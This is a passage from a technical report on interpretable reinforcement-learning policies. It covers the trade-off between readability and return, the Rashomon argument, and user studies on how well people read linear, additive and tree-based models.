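3. From any other position, go to whichever corner of the current rectangle gives the lowest total of the distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal.

This loses nothing because a free rectangle has no obstacles inside. The agent can only move along the axes, so all routes across the rectangle that never double back are equally long. If a shortest path leaves the rectangle in the middle of a side, the agent can reroute it through a corner without making it longer.

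A decision tree can carry out the policy. It finds the current rectangle by binary search, first over vertical strips and then over horizontal ones, and then compares the corners two at a time. Suppose one corner is at (0, 0) and 12 steps from the goal, and another is at (5, 0) and 8 steps away. From a point (x, y) between them, the route through the first corner takes x + y + 12 steps and the route through the second takes 5 − x + y + 8, so the tree only has to test whether x is at most 0.5.

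For a fixed number of dimensions, the depth of this tree grows only logarithmically with k. The result also holds if every move fails with some fixed probability and leaves the agent in place. Mansour and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between readability and return in such mazes.

Whether the tree is readable depends on which sense of simulatability is meant. With ten obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction and 484 rectangles. Ten tests find the rectangle and three more choose the corner, so a single decision takes about 13 tests. With 20 obstacles, a decision takes about 15 tests, but there are up to 1,764 rectangles (calculated here). The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its number of leaves, so understanding the whole policy requires reading something close to the full map.

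The bound also contains a term of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions, because a box in d dimensions has that many corners. This term is 4 for a flat maze and 131,072 for a space with 17 dimensions, the number of features in HalfCheetah. The algorithm also needs a map of the obstacles. Mansour and colleagues write that for Go, chess and Atari, it is unknown how much performance is lost by requiring an interpretable policy, and that a good readable policy may exist that nobody has found.

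### The Rashomon argument

There is also a broader argument that such policies should often exist. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform within a chosen margin of the best one (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues that if this set is large, it often contains at least one interpretable model.

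For policies, the natural version is the set of all policies whose return comes within a margin of the best return. Sequential tasks can make this set enormous. Take an empty grid with the goal in the bottom left corner at (0, 0), and the 100 positions whose coordinates both run from 1 to 10. In each of them, moving left and moving down are equally good, because the agent has to do both eventually. The choices are independent, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ different optimal policies for these positions alone, or about 10³⁰ (worked here). One of them is

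if x > 0, move left; else move down.

Training a network on reward does not necessarily produce this policy. The network may choose left in some positions and down in others, in a pattern that looks complicated but is arbitrary. A surrogate that copies the network then needs many rules to reproduce the pattern, and its designer may wrongly conclude that the task requires a complex policy. Training the surrogate directly on reward, or with advantages as in EXPLAIN, avoids this problem.

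The argument can also be made with probabilities. With eight features, ten possible thresholds each, two directions and four actions, there are 640 one-condition rules and about a billion decision lists with three rules and a default. If, for illustration, one list in ten million came close to the best return, there would be about 100 good ones. But the rate could be zero. For example, no short list comes close to an expert that follows the majority vote of 17 features.

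Readable policies can differ greatly and still perform alike. For PPO agents in CartPole, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weight, while the formula from *ReShap* gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the angular velocity. Someone who read only one formula could easily overestimate how much its weights matter.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a much narrower definition. The set contains policies that trained on the same data and behave identically but differ internally, for instance in which features they depend on most. The paper found such sets among neural policies trained from different random starting weights. This matters for explanations, because two networks that always act the same way can still depend most on different features. The result doesn't support the simplicity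 argument, because every policy tested was a network.

However, their method of comparison could help evaluate surrogates. Starting from the initial state, a program computes the policy's action, adds every state that could follow to a map, and repeats this for each new state until no more turn up. If a network and a surrogate produce the same map of states and transitions, they earn the same return, even if they disagree in states that neither reaches. The method requires an exact model of the task and few enough states to enumerate, so it suits small grids better than robots.

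### Existing is not the same as findable

Even when a good readable policy exists for a task, several results suggest that finding it can be the hard part. Testing each of the billion lists above for ten episodes of 1,000 steps would take about ten trillion simulated steps. On Lunar Lander, Paleja and colleagues trained a good eight-leaf tree, but hardening a soft tree of the same size gave a very bad one.

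*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why it is hard to train trees directly on a trade-off between reward and interpretability. It shows that algorithms which do this are in effect solving a partially observable problem, in which the agent doesn't see the full state, and such problems are known to be hard in general. The problem is partially observable because a tree chooses its action from the results of a few tests, and states that give the same results can't be told apart. When the learner could observe everything it needed for the task, reinforcement learning consistently found optimal trees.

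If a readable policy falls short in an experiment, the class may be too weak, or the algorithm may have missed a good member of it because the search is hard. The gap in return between trained policies is therefore only an upper limit on the return lost by requiring a readable policy. The proofs about danger zones, exclusive-or and diagonals rule out exact copies, but they don't show how much return the best policy in the class would lose.

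### Linear, additive and list policies side by side

A search found no study that tests linear policies, GAMs and decision lists on the same sequential tasks, though one may exist. The closest comparisons each leave out at least one of the three.

| Comparison | Linear policy | Additive policy | Lists or trees with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated treatment trials | yes | no | lists |
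| Kohler and colleagues, control, robots and Atari | yes | no | trees |
| *ReShap*, Atari and Lunar Lander | yes | no | trees |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, control and robots | on four tasks | no | trees |
| Bruninx and colleagues, wind farm | no | yes | trees |
| Acero and Li, walking robot | no | yes | no |

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested RuleFit, which is close to an additive policy, except that a single rule can combine several features. In a bachelor's thesis, Polenciuc (2025) examined the trade-off only among tree-based models, comparing compact trees with a large XGBoost ensemble on recorded data.

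The empty cells matter most for additive policies. The EBMs came much closer to the wind farm's neural expert than small trees did, but none of these studies shows whether a few curves recover more of the return lost by a linear policy than a few rules do. The additive studies used a wind farm and a robot, while the list studies used mostly medical decisions, so differences in results between these papers could come from the task rather than the policy class.

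A fair test would also need a measure of readability that works for curves, and the two proxies used by Kohler and colleagues, size and time, don't. An additive policy for Lunar Lander with 32 bins for each continuous feature has 788 numbers, 22 times as many as the linear policy (calculated here), so it looks far less readable by size. The two policies are close in time, since the additive policy looks up 32 entries and the linear policy does 32 multiplications. A person would see the additive policy as 32 small plots, and experiments with readers would be needed to measure how well people read them.

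## Which of these policies can people read correctly?

Few experiments have tested how well people read policies, but several have tested people on linear and additive models that make one-off predictions. These experiments measure whether people can predict the model's output, whether they notice when it is wrong, and whether they trust it. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In the largest study, the display that made a model easiest to predict also made people worse at catching its mistakes.

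### Working out the next action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for Cart Pole: a hard decision tree, a hard decision list and a simplified network. For each policy, participants had to work out which action it would take in each of five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. They rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished both much faster. Judging from the test statistics, nearly all of them were fastest with the list and slowest with the network.

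Trees and lists took less time to use and were rated more pleasant. The study does not report how many of the traced actions were correct, so it does not show whether people read trees and lists more accurately.

The network was also a linear policy, because it had no activation functions and its layers therefore combine into one weighted sum per action. Cart Pole has four features and two actions, so the whole network reduces to a rule with four weights and a constant, like the one SILVER extracted for the same task. The participants instead had to work through a network diagram, though with simplified weights. Afterwards they saw the original network, which was also linear, and consistently said they would have given up on it. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing lists against a linear policy, but the diagram put the linear policy at a disadvantage.

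*ReShap* reports a larger study, which asked 50 people to trace a decision tree for MsPacman in four game states. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and at the end each participant rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper gives the results only as charts of the distributions of answers, times and ratings. The study tested no second policy, so even high accuracy wouldn't show that trees are easier to read than other kinds of policy.

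The questions also don't match the printed tree. The tree's first test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but each question gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12 (6,909.6, 2,007.8 and 15,111.7 in the first question), so nobody could get past that test. The participants may have worked with an earlier version of the tree, in which case their answers don't show how well people can read the one in the paper.

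*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides much better evidence on accuracy. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw eight facts about each of several New York apartments and used a linear model to estimate the selling prices. Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight features. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

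In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before they saw it. Those who saw two weights came closest, and those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none.

### How many parts are too many

The two-feature model is easy to calculate in one's head. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so two bathrooms and 900 square feet contribute $1.6 million before the constant. The eight-feature model needs six more products, some of them negative. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people. The participants also received a flat payment, which gave them little reason to do long sums. An engineer who has to approve a policy would probably take more care, and so may be able to handle more than eight weights.

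*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) surveyed people on how easy they found such models to understand. The method adds up one contribution per feature, and an opaque model supplies the rest of the prediction. People found a version with six contributions and an opaque share of 10 per cent easier to understand than a fully visible linear model with 14 features. Their ratings fell when the opaque share rose to 40 per cent. The result suggests that readers may prefer a short, incomplete account to a long, complete one, but the differences were small, and a feeling of ease is a doubtful measure when part of the model is hidden.

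Policies can exceed these sizes. The linear Mountain Car policy has nine numbers, but a linear policy with 40 features and four actions has 164. If people had trouble with eight weights, nobody is likely to keep 164 in mind. Setting most of the weights to zero would help, provided the return doesn't fall much.

Long decision lists cause a different problem. Silva and colleagues print a full list for Lunar Lander in which many rules can never apply, because earlier rules catch every state that would meet their conditions. For example, a list might begin:

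if falling faster than 0.1, fire the main engine; else if falling faster than 0.3, fire the left engine.

The second rule can never apply, since anything that falls faster than 0.3 also falls faster than 0.1. A reader who uses it to look up what the policy does at high speed will get the wrong answer. Software can delete such rules before anyone reads the list, as Silva and colleagues did for the versions in the main part of their paper, but it can't make the remaining rules independent of each other.

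### Spotting a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice errors by using a flaw in their model, which adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. They made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its second and third bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as its entire floor area does (calculated here). A careful reader should see that the prediction is too high and give a much lower estimate.

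People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers then varied the procedure to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Harmful |
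| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before seeing the model, then revise | None found |
| 4, no warning | 397 | See the prediction, then estimate the price | Harmful |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a message that the apartment is unusual | None found |

The warning and the early estimate both direct attention to the apartment itself. This fits the explanation Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour, that the weights take up attention people would otherwise give to the case. They suggest that decision aids could flag unusual cases automatically and hide the weights until someone asks for them. In the first two experiments, for a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, visible weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but people who saw them made worse estimates of the actual selling price.

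The researchers could easily tell from the weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice, and they designed the test cases accordingly. They add that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants missed the flaw in the same formula, but they had to price one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for weaknesses and had no decision to make. This suggests that a linear policy's weights are most useful to an engineer who examines the policy before deployment, and that showing them to an operator who watches it run could do harm.

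### Reading curves

Additive models should be easier to check, because an odd effect shows up as an odd shape on a plot. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used the curves of a GAM. The other five used SHAP, software that explains a model's predictions with Shapley values, on a set of boosted trees. Participants studied a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several problems in the data.

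| Planted problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which makes the predictions spike at 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

The participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and concluded that it "makes sense". The price curve of the wind farm policy had a similarly abrupt jump that was real, so readers can't tell from a plot alone whether a jump is real.

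Kaur and colleagues surveyed another 197 people with machine learning experience, asking what the axes of the plots meant. For the single-feature plots, only 1.9 per cent described the score axis accurately and another 7.5 per cent got it partly right. Nearly half didn't understand it at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. GAM users still answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort, so people can apparently look up a value on a curve without knowing what it stands for.

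This probably matters less for a policy with a continuous action, whose curves are in the same units as the action, than for one with discrete actions, where only the differences between the actions' scores affect the choice. None of these studies tested either kind of additive policy on readers.

Even a curve that someone reads correctly can misrepresent the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) treats data fidelity, meaning how accurately a curve represents the data, as a separate property, and tests whether GAMs fitted by different algorithms agree. Part of the comparison uses simulated data, where the true pattern is known. Each way of generating the data may favour a particular algorithm, so the paper scores every algorithm on its worst case. In distillation, a designer can fit GAMs with two algorithms and query the expert in the states where their curves disagree.

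### Trust without understanding

Readers' confidence is hard to interpret, although it is the easiest outcome to collect. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed both equally closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's predictions were less accurate than the model itself, so relying on it more would have improved their accuracy.

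Kaur and colleagues found that their survey participants were too trusting. About half of them saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users. Yet the group as a whole rated the model about as ready for deployment as those who saw the correct plots. Across the survey, 18 per cent gave a low rating for deployment, 14 per cent gave a neutral one, and about two thirds thought the model was ready.

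The reader's experience also matters. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found a similar contrast: novices used interpretable models out of curiosity, while experts aimed for efficiency and caution. A panel of novices could therefore rate the same policy as more trustworthy than a panel of experts would.

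A high rating counts in a policy's favour only if a worse policy would get a lower one. To test this, a study has to include policies of different quality or deliberately damaged ones, as the study of the income model did with its rearranged plots. The trust ratings in *ReShap* cover only one tree, so they can't show whether readers would have noticed a bad one.

### Features that nobody can name

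The three outcomes also come apart when features have no meaning. The MsPacman surrogates in *ReShap*, for example, rely on 16 unlabelled image features. For one state, the linear regression gives

5.68 − 0.419 × 8.85 + 0.190 × 4.40 + 0.0651 × 8.25 + 0.272 × 12.54 ≈ 6.76

which rounds to action 7. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce this and predict the action perfectly. They still won't know whether Ms. Pac-Man is heading for a pellet or a ghost, so they can't judge whether action 7 is a mistake.

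A more readable policy class wouldn't help a reader who doesn't know what the features mean. A GAM would show a curve over "feature 13", and a rule list would compare it with a threshold. A warning that feature 13 is unusually high wouldn't help either. The warning about the odd apartment worked because everyone knows that homes with one bedroom seldom have three bathrooms, and readers have no such knowledge about feature 13.

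Lunar Lander's features are physical, so readers can check the policy against what they know. Vertical velocity had the largest average influence on all three neural agents, as one would expect of a craft that has to land softly. If the largest influence had come from the left leg's contact sensor, an engineer would have had reason to investigate.

*ReShap* lists its features' lack of meaning as a limitation and proposes using vision-language models to obtain meaningful ones. That could work if the policy is then built on those new features. Naming the existing 16 features would be riskier, because a label such as "distance to the nearest ghost" might be right in most states and wrong in a few. Readers would then misjudge the policy in those few states, and more confidently than if the feature were identified only by a number.

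### From one decision to a whole episode

Every question in these studies was about a single prediction or action, so the results apply most directly to a reader who sees the current state and wants to know the next action. Someone who predicts the next action correctly 95 per cent of the time would be correct on about 190 of the 200 steps in a Mountain Car episode, if they saw the true state each time.

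Forecasting the whole episode from its first state is much harder. If mistakes are independent, the same reader has about a 0.004 per cent chance of getting all 200 actions right, and a reader who is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 13 per cent chance (calculated here). Readers also need to know how each action changes the state, which no policy contains. For Mountain Car, they must work through the equation for velocity at every step. At 20 seconds a step, the episode would take more than an hour. People cannot keep up with a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, so they can only read its policy before it runs or after something has gone wrong.

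A weight is also a poor guide to what a feature does over an episode. Part of the problem exists even in one-off predictions. The eight-feature apartment model has a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think may have confused people. Adding a bedroom also increases the total number of rooms, so it changes two features. The negative weight corrects for this overlap and doesn't mean that an extra bedroom lowers the price.

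In a sequential task, each action also affects later features. The controller described earlier removes a fixed share of the deviation from a target at every step. With a weight of −0.5, a deviation of 8 leads to corrections of 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 8. With a weight of −0.1, the corrections are 0.8, 0.72, 0.648 and so on, which also add up to 8 (calculated for this report). The first weight is five times as large, but it only makes the policy correct the deviation sooner, since the total correction is the same.

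A feature can even have a weight of zero and still drive the policy's behaviour. Suppose a room is d degrees below its target, the heating raises the temperature by 0.5d each hour, and the weather lowers it by c degrees. An hour later the room is

d − 0.5d + c = 0.5d + c

degrees below target. This settles at d = 2c, where the heating adds exactly the c degrees that the weather takes away. When c rises from 1 to 3, the heating triples, although the policy contains no term for the weather (worked here).

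Such indirect effects matter to anyone who wants to confirm that a policy ignores a feature. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that policy makers may demand transparency to ensure that a judicial model doesn't use race or a proxy for it. A zero weight on race shows that race has no direct effect on the current decision. But earlier decisions may have affected racial groups differently, and the policy will respond to those effects through its other features.

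Curves and rules have the same limit, because neither shows how much a feature affects the whole episode. A rule that applies once in 200 steps may prevent a crash. The trees in *ReShap* show how many recorded states reached each leaf, so a reader can see how often a rule applies but not how much the outcome depends on it. An engineer can measure a feature's effect on the episode by changing it in the starting state, running the simulator with and without the change, and comparing the two episodes, which works just as well for a neural network.
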